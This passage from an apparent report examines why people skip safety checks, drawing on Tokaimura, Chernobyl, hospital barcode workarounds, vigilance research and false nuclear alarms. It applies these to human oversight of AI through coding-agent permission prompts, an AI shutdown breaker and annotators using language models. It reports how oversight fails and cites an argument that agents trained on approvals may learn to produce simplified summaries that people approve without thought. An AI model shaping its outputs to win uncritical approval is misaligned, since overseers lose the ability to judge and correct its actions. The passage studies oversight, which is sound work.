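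The government-approved process had two main protections. It limited each batch to 2.4 kg of uranium. It also required workers to dissolve the powder in a purpose-built tank and pump the solution into narrow storage tanks, whose shape let enough neutrons escape to prevent a chain reaction.

Staff made the first change in 1986, when they began dissolving the powder in a stainless-steel bucket, according to *U.S. DOE Trip Report of Visit to Tokyo and Tokai-mura, Japan* (Richardson, 2000), which contains the findings of three American nuclear experts. The bucket saved time, but nobody reviewed or approved the change. *An Analysis of Tokaimura Nuclear Criticality Accident*, by Tsuchiya, Tanabe and colleagues, dates the buckets to about 1993 instead.

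JCO later added the bucket to its own written procedure. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Report on the Preliminary Fact Finding Mission* (1999) dates this to November 1996, while NRC (2000) gives 1997. The manufacturing and quality divisions approved the new procedure, but the safety division did not review it. Company spokesmen told the media that the company hadn't submitted it to the regulator because it knew the regulator would refuse.

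The experts in Richardson's delegation found that the new procedure also let six or seven batches, about 15 kg of uranium, collect in the narrow tanks. This exceeded the licence limit, but the shape of the tanks still prevented a chain reaction. JCO had lost one of its two protections without any visible consequence, much as Rasmussen's model would predict.

In September 1999, three workers made the final change, which even JCO's own revised procedure did not allow. They carried the solution from the bucket in a smaller container and poured it through a funnel into a precipitation vessel. The approved process used that vessel for a later step and for only one batch at a time. The vessel was 45 cm wide, and a surrounding jacket of cooling water reflected neutrons back inside.

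The three workers poured four batches into the vessel on 29 September without incident. The next morning they added two more, and a chain reaction began at about 10:35 as they were pouring the seventh. The Nuclear Safety Commission's *A Summary of the Report of the Criticality Accident Investigation Committee* (1999), the official Japanese account, estimates that the vessel had received about 16.6 kg of uranium, almost seven times the limit. The reaction continued for about 20 hours, until other employees drained the cooling water. Two of the three workers died.

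### Why the fatal change looked harmless

JCO taught its workers the limits on how much uranium they could handle, but company officials told the American experts that the workers were "not trained on consequences of criticality" (a self-sustaining chain reaction). The experts concluded that the workers would not have known why the limits or the choice of equipment mattered to their safety.

According to Tsuchiya and colleagues, the workers later explained that staff had mixed as much as 16 kg of uranium in the narrow tank without any trouble in 1995 and 1996, so they thought the same amount would be safe in the precipitation vessel. This is a reasonable conclusion for someone who thinks that only the quantity matters, but the workers didn't know that the narrow tank's shape had made 16 kg safe.

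Someone who understood the physics could have told the changes at JCO apart, but to anyone else they all looked like more convenient ways to hold the same liquid. A single batch in a bucket stayed within the mass limit. Several batches in a narrow tank exceeded the limit, but the tank's shape still provided protection. Several batches in the wide vessel exceeded the limit without that protection.

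The workers suspected they might be missing something. According to Tsuchiya and colleagues, they asked an expert in the company's management whether they could safely mix the solution in the precipitation vessel. He said they could, apparently because he thought they were using low-enriched uranium. They may not have mentioned the enrichment because they didn't know it mattered. The technician could have the same difficulty if she called an engineer to ask whether a cooling alarm could wait until morning, and even a well-informed engineer might say yes.

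### Ignorance, schedule pressure and weak inspection

The NRC judged that the accident would "in all likelihood" not have happened if the workers had known that certain actions could start a chain reaction. The Nuclear Safety Commission named a lack of awareness of this risk as the underlying cause. But both found other causes, and JCO had reasons to work faster. Its sales fell from 3.25 billion yen in 1991 to 1.72 billion in 1998, and it cut its technical staff from 34 to 20. The NRC reports that the company had recently laid off about a third of its workforce and was under pressure to deliver the Joyo order on time. Two of the three workers had never run this process before.

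Schedule pressure probably explains the final change only in combination with ignorance of the danger. The pressure explains why the workers wanted a quicker method. They also told investigators that working conditions were bad, and that they hoped to finish early so that newcomers arriving in October could learn the job from its first step. But two of them were right beside the vessel, one holding the funnel and the other pouring, and it is hard to believe they would knowingly have risked their lives to save a few hours.

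The date of the first change also affects how far pressure was to blame. If staff began using buckets in about 1993, the change fits well with the fall in sales. If they began in 1986, they were taking shortcuts years before the decline that Tsuchiya and colleagues describe, perhaps because the bucket was easier.

Government inspectors had last carried out a formal inspection in 1992. If the 1986 date is right, at least one inspection took place after the buckets were introduced and didn't end their use. From 1998 inspectors also patrolled the site monthly and visited the building twice, but nobody was working there either time. Better inspection might have ended the use of buckets and prompted a wider review. It would have been less likely to catch the final change directly, because the workers began pouring on the afternoon of 29 September and the accident happened the next morning.

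Managers misjudged the danger too. Tsuchiya and colleagues trace the accident to top managers who thought a chain reaction was impossible, combined with kaizen, the Japanese practice of continuous improvement by everyone from managers to workers. At JCO, workers often changed a method first, and the manual was revised afterwards to match. In 1995 the company's safety committee examined what staff were actually doing and approved it as posing no danger of a chain reaction. Training the three workers might well have prevented the final change, but the people above them would still have believed a chain reaction was impossible.

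The case for explaining the hazard may be weaker for the technician than for JCO's workers. If the workers had known that exceeding the limits could kill them within weeks, they would have had an obvious reason to comply. The technician would probably be in no immediate danger if she left the breaker closed, so knowing what it was for might change her behaviour less.

### The American lessons

Richardson's delegation drew five lessons for nuclear work in the United States. Staff at every level should understand chain reactions and their consequences. The people doing the work should know why the controls matter to their safety. Supervisors and inspectors should watch operations closely. Analysts should not rely significantly on worker action to conclude that an accident is not credible. And every site should have a basic emergency plan, even if its analysts think an accident cannot happen.

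JCO's licensing analysis concluded that an accidental chain reaction was not credible, and the regulator agreed. The American experts believed that this conclusion must have depended heavily on workers following the procedures. Because the authorities accepted it, JCO didn't need an emergency plan for such an accident or a dedicated alarm. The village did not order nearby residents to leave until more than four hours after the reaction began. The assumption that workers would follow the procedures had therefore weakened preparations for an accident caused by breaking them.

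An AI company that assumed a technician would always open the breaker might likewise have no plan for what to do if she didn't.

Officials at a Japanese research institute asked the American experts how far one must prepare for workers who follow no rules. The experts answered that workers should understand why the rules matter. That understanding would help, but the experts also warned against relying on worker action, which is arguably a better answer because people who understand a hazard still make mistakes.

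### The rod reserve at Chernobyl

A partial explanation can also leave people unable to judge a change. At the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine, operators had to keep a reserve equivalent to at least 15 control rods in the reactor. These rods absorb neutrons, which slows the chain reaction.

IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) reports that operators thought the reserve of control rods was for keeping power evenly distributed across the very large reactor. It was, but it also had a safety role they didn't know about. With fewer rods inserted, steam bubbles in the cooling water sped up the chain reaction more strongly, so a rise in power could cause a further rise. Fully withdrawn rods also could not slow the reaction quickly. Because of a design fault, they could even speed it up in the lower part of the reactor as they began to go back in.

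In the hours before the explosion on 26 April 1986, the operators let the reserve fall below the minimum while preparing for a test. NEI Magazine reports that later calculations put it at about eight rods shortly before the accident. The operators probably didn't know the figure, because the computer took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate it and was about 50 metres from the control desk. Someone who thought the limit existed only to keep the power even might reasonably go below it for a while and watch the power instead, but knowing its safety role would have given them a strong reason to stop the test.

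This violation lasted hours rather than developing over years, but the reactor itself had changed over time. A new reactor of this type contained extra neutron absorbers, which the designers allowed staff to remove as the fuel burned. Removing them made the reactor's stability depend much more on the control rods. The reserve therefore became more important to safety, but the operators still thought of it as a way to balance the power. Similarly, the AI company might move a far more capable system onto the technician's row without anyone thinking to change her instruction sheet.

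The operators' ignorance was only one cause of the accident. The IAEA's advisers put more weight on the reactor's design in 1992 than they had in 1986, though they still considered some of the operators' critical actions "most ill judged". Specialists had discovered the fault in the rods at another plant in 1983. The chief design organisation told other plants that it would restrict the full withdrawal of rods, but it never did. Staff also believed that any arrangement of rods was safe as long as the total reached 15, but the rods' positions mattered too, so even perfect obedience to the limit would not have guaranteed safety.

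### Objections to the idea of drift

The most common objection is that drift is much easier to see after an accident than before it. Rasmussen himself pointed out that people almost never follow rules exactly, so an investigator can nearly always find somebody who broke one. Dekker makes a similar point about the Alaska Airlines crash, where the faults that are obvious in the wreckage were part of normal work to the mechanics.

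Researchers also learn about drift mostly from organisations that had accidents. Richardson's delegation found that the Tokaimura accident resembled 21 earlier accidents of the same kind, with features such as rarely used materials, misused equipment, poorly trained workers and infrequent inspection. But the delegation did not count the plants that had these features and never had an accident, so researchers can use the similarities to identify possible risks but not to estimate how likely an accident is.

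Another objection is that organisations need some departures from procedure. Rasmussen observed that civil servants can strike by "working-according-to-rules", and that even nuclear operators often modify their instructions for good reasons. Whoever writes a rule usually has one task in mind, while the person following it may have several to do at once.

Thick volumes of rules followed the shooting-down of the helicopters, but Dekker (2003) argues that more procedures do not necessarily prevent the next incident, and that urging people to obey them does not necessarily increase compliance. After Tokaimura, the Nuclear Safety Commission's chairman warned of similar trade-offs, saying that manuals can weaken people's ability to manage themselves and that holding people too strictly responsible can lead to cover-ups.

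Rasmussen thought safety campaigns could hold back drift only while they continued. He preferred to show people where the safety boundary is and let them learn to work near it. For the technician's manager, the boundary would be the longest time an amber lamp could safely go unseen. Her employer could print that limit on the instruction sheet without explaining it, for example as "Read the panel at least every 24 hours." But JCO also gave its workers a limit without explaining it, and they exceeded it almost sevenfold.

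## Why do people work around safety steps whose point they cannot see?

People usually work around a safety step because skipping it saves time immediately and almost never has visible consequences. They are more tempted to do this when they can't see the point of the step. But nurses and programmers who know why they are checking something also take shortcuts, especially when the check is slow, badly designed or repeated too often.

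### The cost of one skipped check

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the night technician's 02:00 round takes ten minutes and she values her time at $30 an hour. The lamp turns amber on one night in 2,000. She thinks missing the amber light would lead to a $5,000 repair, while the safeguard's designer expects a $50 million loss because the AI system would keep running. She also thinks there is a one-in-1,000 chance that her supervisor will notice a skipped round and reprimand her, and she would pay $500 to avoid the reprimand.

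| | As the technician sees it | As the designer sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved by skipping | $5 | $5 |
| Expected loss from a missed amber lamp | $2.50 | $25,000 |
| Expected cost of a reprimand | $0.50 | – |
| Net result of skipping | gain of $2 | loss of about $25,000 |

The technician gains by skipping the round, even if she cares about her employer's repair bill as much as her own. For the designer, skipping costs 5,000 times what it saves. Even if an amber lamp were a hundred times rarer than the designer thought, skipping would still cost 50 times what it saved.

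She is unlikely to learn from experience that skipping rounds is a mistake. If she skips one night in ten, she misses about 36 rounds a year, and there is a 98% chance that the lamp was green on all of them. Each harmless skip makes the next one seem safer, which is how a shortcut becomes normal practice.

People don't make this calculation during a night shift, but it suggests two ways to change her decision. Her employer could tell her the truth, which would raise the loss she expects, or move the panel next to a door she already uses, so that reading it takes ten seconds and skipping it saves only about eight cents. Moving the panel would work even if she still believed in the cooling alarm.

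### Barcodes in hospitals

The most detailed evidence on workarounds comes from hospitals that use barcodes to prevent mistakes with medicines. A nurse scans the barcodes on the medicine and the patient's wristband, and a computer raises an alert if they don't match the patient's prescriptions. For *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (2008), Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues watched nurses, interviewed staff, sat in on meetings and analysed a month of computer logs at five American hospitals.

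The study found 15 kinds of workaround. In seven, somebody leaves out a step. For example, a nurse doesn't scan the patient, or a second nurse confirms a high-risk medicine without looking at it. In another kind, a nurse records a medicine as given before the patient has taken it.

The remaining seven change how staff carry out a step. Nurses stuck spare copies of patients' barcodes on doorframes, carts and the scanner, or wore them on their sleeves, so that they could scan a copy instead of the patient's wristband. Some scanned one packet several times instead of scanning each packet once. Others muted the alarms to avoid disturbing patients.

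Koppel and colleagues listed 31 probable causes of workarounds, many of them mundane. Medicine labels tore or smudged, patients chewed their wristbands, and scanner batteries died. Some barcodes were hidden under labels reminding staff to scan them. Some computer carts were too big for the patients' rooms, so a nurse at the bedside couldn't see an alert on the screen in the corridor.

A nurse who can't or won't scan can override the system and give a reason. Nurses did this for 10.3% of medicines and 4.2% of patient checks. They mostly cited problems with equipment and materials. Of about 31,800 medicine overrides, 24,620 were for an unspecified scanning failure and 5,062 for a missing or unreadable barcode. Of about 6,000 patient overrides, 3,631 were for a missing or unreadable wristband. The logs contained only four overrides by nurses who saw no need to scan.

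Those four overrides are weak evidence that nurses saw the point of scanning, because few people would admit they didn't in a log their employer can read. Koppel and colleagues found through observations and interviews that some staff didn't know scanning added anything to their own checks. Others trusted the scanner so much that they stopped reading labels.

Some of the most misleading workarounds also don't show up in the logs. A nurse who scans a spare barcode on a doorframe leaves a record of a perfect check, and so does the technician when she skips the round and fills in the log anyway.

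The system did catch mistakes. Over a year at four of the hospitals, staff apparently changed what they were doing in response to 23,828 alerts, nearly four for every 1,000 checks. If skipped checks were similar to completed ones, a nurse who skipped one would have missed no such alert more than 99% of the time.

### Errors and workload

In *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration* (2018), van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues had observers follow nurses in four Dutch hospitals as they gave medicines 5,793 times to 1,230 patients. The odds of an error were about three times as high when a nurse used a workaround (adjusted odds ratio 3.06, 95% confidence interval 2.49 to 3.78). If nurses made errors 10% of the time without a workaround, this ratio would imply about 25% with one.

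The workarounds did not necessarily cause the errors, because a rushed nurse may be more likely both to take a shortcut and to make a mistake. Missed doses made up 78% of the errors, and skipping a scan isn't an obvious way to miss a dose. A nurse could still miss one this way if she records a tablet as taken while she is crushing it and then gets called away.

*Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* (van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues, 2020) uses the same observations to examine when nurses take shortcuts. Nurses used at least one workaround for 62.7% of the medicines they gave, slightly below the 66% in the 2018 paper. The odds of a workaround were 5.6 times as high when each nurse had six or more patients as when each had five or fewer, though the interval was wide (2.9 to 10.8). They were 3.6 times as high in the evening round as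 in the early-morning one. The odds did not differ significantly between nurses with more than two years' experience and newer ones.

Evening nurses presumably know as much about the purpose of scanning as morning nurses, so ignorance is a poor explanation for this pattern. *Nurses’ workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, a review, also points to working conditions, describing studies of workarounds as responses to operational failures and time pressure. Workarounds aren't limited to early or unusual systems. According to Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021), researchers who watched 44 nurses in a Norwegian hospital saw departures from the barcode policy in more than half of their observations.

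### Approving the actions of coding agents

Programmers who use AI coding agents face a similar repeated check, since the agent may ask for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. They know they are supervising an AI system, so they are closer to informed links than to the technician, although they may not understand what a particular command would do.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of the company's coding agent accept 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%. A high rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they read plans more closely, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

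Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were taking part in a coding study but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

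Anthropic was promoting auto mode, so it had an interest in this result. The testers also had less to lose in a test environment than on their own projects. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Even so, 13.6% is low enough that real users could do several times better and still miss most dangerous commands.

The results are also relevant to the technician, whose job is to act when software has failed. Auto mode missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those. A human backup would therefore have reduced the share of missed commands only from 11.0% to 10.4%. The testers would have caught about 16 if their misses had been independent of auto mode's, but the commands that were hard for the software were probably also hard for people.

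Many users avoid permission prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% have used a mode that skips permission checks or told Claude not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that skips the checks. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and that this share grows with experience. Some of that growth may be justified trust, but a user who approves everything can't catch an action that should be refused.

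Programmers describe the same trade-off between time and safety as nurses do. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. One interviewee said that asking for permission defeats the purpose of a fast tool if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Among the 107 people who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. Both figures are probably too low, since people may not notice or admit their own carelessness.

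Poor information is a separate problem from the number of prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports. In 80 of them, users had switched on automatic approval, in some cases to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't make the effects of the command clear. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain anything. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that the action itself may not contain the information someone needs to judge it. A person could approve each step carefully and still miss their combined effect.

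### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer" beyond the fatigue of a single session. An agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can review them properly, so the overseer falls back on quick judgements. Because the agent does the work, the overseer also gets less practice and gradually loses the skill to spot mistakes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this loss of skill in 1983 as an irony of automation, in which operators become less prepared to take over as the system becomes more capable.

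Their argument also includes a feedback loop. If a company treats users' approvals as a sign of success when it trains its agents, a careless approval counts as much as a careful one. The agents may then learn to produce confident, simplified summaries that people approve without much thought, which would weaken oversight further.

They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as people did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while the plan is still unfolding. They also think agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up.

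The evidence for fatigue is stronger than the evidence for lasting loss of skill. Anthropic's experiment is consistent with people becoming less attentive during a session, but it couldn't show whether they lose expertise over months. For evidence of that longer-term loss, Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on users' reports and on research into other uses of AI, such as writing essays. Neither the loss of skill nor the feedback loop applies much to the technician, because she never did the AI system's work and nobody trains it on her decisions. Repetition applies to her, though she reads one lamp a night rather than approving dozens of commands an hour.

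Mitchell and colleagues recommend adding friction at important moments, for example by making overseers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. Koppel and colleagues would remove friction, because they think following a safety policy should almost always be easier than working around it. A designer could do both by removing routine checks and making the few important ones more demanding. Confining an agent to a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, removes many routine checks. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that this reduced permission prompts by 84%.

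But fewer prompts don't guarantee more careful answers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action individually. Another group set a rule in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

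The group with rules saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but the share of excessive actions it blocked was 20 percentage points lower. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions until later. Of the 148 excessive actions that went through in this group, 133 had a person's explicit approval. The number of prompts can't explain the difference, because the group that saw more of them did better. The two designs differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear. People who have written rules may feel they have already dealt with the risk.

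### Annotators who use language models

Annotators can now have a language model do work that a client wanted from a human. A model can answer in seconds, which is tempting for someone who is paid per item, and its answer may look better than their own. The annotator may also not realise that the client wanted a human judgement rather than just a good answer.

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate that 30–40% of crowdworkers relied on language models for writing tasks. It also cites a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for research, said they used models for open-ended questions. The first figure estimates what workers did and the second is based on what they admitted, so their similarity doesn't show that the practice has levelled off.

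Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed workers using language models. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had noticed it, perhaps because they had run more studies or were better at spotting it. The usual signs were an AI-like style and suspiciously fast answers, though neither is conclusive.

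Most of the researchers who had noticed this had also expected it and taken precautions. About two-thirds of these warned workers not to use models, but Velutharambath and colleagues point out that a warning can also give people the idea of using them. Nearly a third disabled copying and pasting. Such measures can reduce the use of models but don't eliminate it. Nine of the 155 researchers used generative AI to fill in parts of this survey. Nobody had told them not to, but they presumably understood better than most people why a survey needs human answers.

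All these figures are about written answers. These studies did not measure how often annotators use a model to label passages for a safety filter, where the work may involve only clicking on a category. If annotators did use one, the filter would learn from another model's judgement and could miss the same things that model misses. The client would be unlikely to notice, because a category looks the same whether a model or a person chose it.

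### What an explanation can fix

Explaining a step can change behaviour by correcting a worker's idea of what is at stake. Signs about patients, for example, reduced missed hand-washing. But explanations don't fix practical obstacles such as an uncharged scanner or a nurse having too many patients. Koppel and colleagues conclude that it is "not enough to tell staff to 'do it right'", and that more rules may not reduce workarounds. They think stressing the safety reasons becomes essential when following the policy remains harder than avoiding it. The technician is a good example, since she still faces a ten-minute walk at 02:00 unless her employer moves the panel.

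Knowing the purpose may also change which steps people skip. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they checked more carefully when an agent asked to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. Similarly, a nurse may reasonably skip the scan when a medicine is urgent or when reaching the wristband would wake the patient. When the technician is covering two buildings and has time for only half her checks, she needs to know what each check is for to choose sensibly. Otherwise she will probably keep the ones her supervisor is most likely to inspect.

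To choose well, people also need to know how a check works. Lichtner and Dowding, in *Mindful Workarounds in Bar Code Medication Administration*, point out that barcode checks can prevent errors only if the nurse completes them before giving the medicine, and for one patient at a time. If a nurse knows that scanning protects patients but does all of it at the end of the round, the scans come too late to prevent errors.

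Telling people only that a rule requires a check is a poor explanation. In the workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of a large pile of student answers, and were told that university regulations required a human to do this. Many tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. Afterwards they wanted to understand their role better and contribute meaningfully.

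An employer can partly separate ignorance from workload by looking at when people skip a step. If the technician misses her round mainly when the site is short-staffed, she probably needs more time or a closer panel. If she misses it just as often on quiet nights, she may not see the point, and telling her what the lamp is for is more likely to help. Her log won't show the pattern, because she fills it in whether or not she does the round, but entry records from an electronic lock on the panel room would.

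## What happens when the alarm is rare or the instructions do not fit?

Even a technician who never skips a round could fail when a real alarm comes. After years of green lamps, she may look less carefully or doubt an amber one. If something happens that isn't on her instruction sheet, she has to work out what to do from a false idea of what the lamp is for. Knowing its real purpose would probably help a little with rare alarms and much more with situations the sheet doesn't cover. But it might also make her hesitate, as some informed people have done when a rare alarm went off.

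### Rare signals

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth accepted a commission to study why British airmen were missing German submarines on their radar, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. He found that people become less likely to notice brief signals the longer they keep watch, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, describe two possible explanations. Watchers may get worse at telling a signal from the background, or they may start to want stronger evidence before reporting one.

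The vigilance decrement hardly applies to the technician, who looks at her panel for a few seconds a night. It matters more for someone who reads an AI agent's logs for a whole shift.

The prevalence effect, the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, is more relevant to her. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers search simulated baggage images and changed how often an image contained a target. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) reports that the volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

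The usual explanation is that when targets are rare, people give up searching sooner and need more evidence before reporting one. Their ability to tell a target from a harmless object stays about the same.

The effect may be stronger for extremely rare targets. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs studied a game in which players look for illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players had less practice at recognising the rarest items, so low expectations may not explain the whole gap. The lamp in the earlier invented example turns amber on one night in 2,000, or 0.05% of the time.

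Professionals miss rare targets too. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports a test by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which expert readers of breast scans missed 30% of cancers in normal clinical work, but 12% of the same cancers when cancers were common in the set.

Researchers still disagree about why people miss rare targets more often. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that some misses happen because people get used to pressing the "absent" key and press it too soon. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, analysed data from 60 people who each searched 1,420 times for a T among L shapes. The T appeared in 10% of searches for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the searches, a message asked whether the person had been thinking about the task. In most of the analyses, mind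 wandering accounted for most of the prevalence effect. This finding relies on people's own reports, but it suggests an inexpensive precaution for the technician. Her employer could have her copy down a changing number displayed beside the lamp, which is hard to do while thinking about something else.

These miss rates don't apply directly to her, because finding a tumour in a scan is much harder than seeing the colour of one lamp in a known place. The alarm's rarity should matter most when the lamp is faint or flickering, because then she has to judge how much evidence is enough.

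Feedback can make the effect worse. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments with road hazards and blood cells in which people became reluctant to report rare targets only if they were told after each answer whether it was right. People apparently learn from the feedback how rare the targets are. The technician has already learned this without feedback, from seeing a thousand green lamps.

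An annotator who gets no feedback could have the opposite problem. In some experiments, people sorting items into categories widened a category as its members became rarer. An annotator who hardly ever sees a dangerous passage might therefore start flagging milder ones.

### Remedies for rarity

Remedies have been hard to find. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried seven, including slower responses and pairs of searchers. Only one, short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, helped people find more rare targets, and it also increased false alarms. However, Kunar and colleagues cite what appear to be the same experiments as evidence that a second searcher does help, so it is unclear even here whether adding a second person works.

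Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, scattered extra targets through the task and gave feedback on them. People then missed fewer real targets, but the improvement was mostly limited to targets that resembled the extra ones. The equivalent for the technician would be a seeded test, a fake demand inserted into her normal work. If the tests always used a steady amber lamp, they might not prepare her for a flickering one.

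Kunar and colleagues came closest to testing whether knowing the stakes helps. In one of their experiments, people searching for rare cancers in breast scans missed fewer if they had first read about the medical importance of the task. This is encouraging, but the groups had only 20 people each, none with medical training. Everyone also knew they were looking for cancer, so the experiment tested an extra reminder, like the hand-washing signs.

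Their other results were mixed. Signing a pledge to do their best helped people find rare letters but not rare cancers. Falsely telling people that they were missing about 40% of cancers made them miss fewer, but also report more cancers that weren't there. The technician's equivalent of such a false alarm is an unnecessary shutdown.

### When the instructions run out

In 1983 Rasmussen, whose later account of drift is described above, divided skilled work into three levels. Skill-based behaviour is practised action that needs almost no conscious thought, like walking the usual route to the panel. Rule-based behaviour applies a known rule to a situation the person recognises, such as "if the lamp is amber, open the breaker". When no rule fits, people need knowledge-based behaviour. They decide what they are trying to achieve, use their understanding of the system to predict what each possible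 action would do, and choose one. This is slow, and even experts often get it wrong.

The technician can work at the first two levels as well as anyone. For the third she needs a goal and an accurate idea of the system, and her cover story misleads her about both. She can still reason, perhaps very well, but she will be trying to solve a cooling problem rather than the real one. HEART's factor for unfamiliar situations multiplies the error rates of informed and uninformed technicians by the same amount, so it probably understates the difference between them.

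Suppose the lamp is amber but the breaker has jammed. If she thinks the lamp is a cooling alarm, she might turn up the chilled water, open the rack doors and leave a note for the morning shift. All of this would keep the AI system running. An informed technician would look for another way to cut the power, such as a breaker further up the line, and check that no backup supply had taken over.

Or suppose a manager rings and tells her to leave the row running until morning. Managers are entitled to decide how much heat the machines can take, so she has no reason to object. If she knew what the breaker was for, she would ask whether the manager knew too, and would probably call the AI company before agreeing.

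A flickering lamp calls for a judgement about costs. Let p be the chance that the flicker is a real demand, L the loss if she ignores a real one, and C the cost of an unnecessary shutdown. She should open the breaker if:

p × L > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (C + L)

Suppose an unnecessary shutdown costs $20,000, and L is again $5,000 to the technician and $50 million to the designer. By her figures, she should act only if she is more than 80% sure that the flicker is real. The designer would want her to act if the chance were above 0.04%, or one in 2,500. If one flicker in 100 were real, she would be right to leave the breaker closed by her own figures, but disastrously wrong by the designer's.

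Her employer could cover all three situations by adding rules to the sheet. The new rules could say that a flicker counts as amber, that a second breaker is the backup for the first, and that nobody may delay a shutdown without a code word. That would return her to the rule-based level, where her ignorance matters less. But this works only for situations that somebody foresaw. If engineers moved the AI system to another room that afternoon, she might follow the sheet and open a breaker that no longer controls it. An informed technician who noticed the empty racks would want to know where the machines had gone.

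### The 1971 emergency broadcast

Three false alarms about nuclear attack show how people who know the purpose of a warning respond to one that doesn't fit their expectations. The earliest involved the Emergency Broadcast System, which the United States had set up to warn the public of an attack and put the President on the air. At 9:30 a.m. on Saturday 20 February 1971, a clerk who had worked at a warning centre in Colorado Springs for 15 years loaded the wrong tape and sent radio and television stations a real alert instead of the usual test.

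The alert carried the correct code word for the day, but most stations didn't act on it, the trade magazine Broadcasting (1971) reported the following week. Tests had arrived every Saturday morning and Sunday evening for ten years, about a thousand in all, and none had been a real alert. One New York executive called the odds of a real emergency at exactly the test time "astronomical".

The New York stations also looked for other signs of an attack. At one, the bells that were supposed to ring with a real alert stayed silent. Staff at another noticed that their network wasn't sending emergency reports. Executives at a third said they might have switched to emergency programming during something like the Cuban missile crisis, but there was no such crisis that morning. They also considered the chaos a false alarm could cause. In Washington, the major stations had a direct line to the White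 House, and nothing had come over it.

This is knowledge-based reasoning, and it depended on knowing what the alert was for. Someone who thought the message was about a technical fault in the network would not have asked whether there was an international crisis.

But the stations' doubts would have delayed the warning if the attack had been real. An enemy who knew the timetable could also have attacked at 9:30 on a Saturday. Many other stations saw the alert only after the cancellation had arrived, so they neither obeyed it nor judged it false. Senator John Stennis concluded that the tests had become so routine that many stations no longer gave an alert the attention it demanded.

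The main station for the Chicago area did follow the procedure. Its staff checked the code word twice and began the emergency broadcast eight minutes after the message finished printing. The system was supposed to work with five minutes' warning, so even this station would have been late. The station stopped the broadcast two minutes later, when a news agency reported the mistake.

### The 2018 Hawaii missile alert

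In Hawaii on 13 January 2018, an emergency worker made the opposite mistake and took a drill for a real attack. Wiley (2018), in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*, reported the findings of Federal Communications Commission (FCC) investigators. At 8:05 a supervisor pretending to be from the US military's Pacific Command phoned the officers who had just come on duty and played a recording. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but it also included the sentence "this is not a drill", contrary to the agency's script for the drill.

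The other officers who heard the recording understood that it was an exercise. The officer at the alert terminal later wrote of hearing "this is not a drill" but not the word "exercise". At 8:07 this officer chose the live alert from a menu that listed live and test messages together. The software showed the same prompt it showed for tests, "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?", and the officer clicked yes.

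The investigators could not interview the officer, so they could not fully judge whether this account was true. DW's *Top officials resign after false missile alert in Hawaii* reports that the officer had also confused drills with real events before. The case may therefore be better evidence about one person than about how informed people usually behave.

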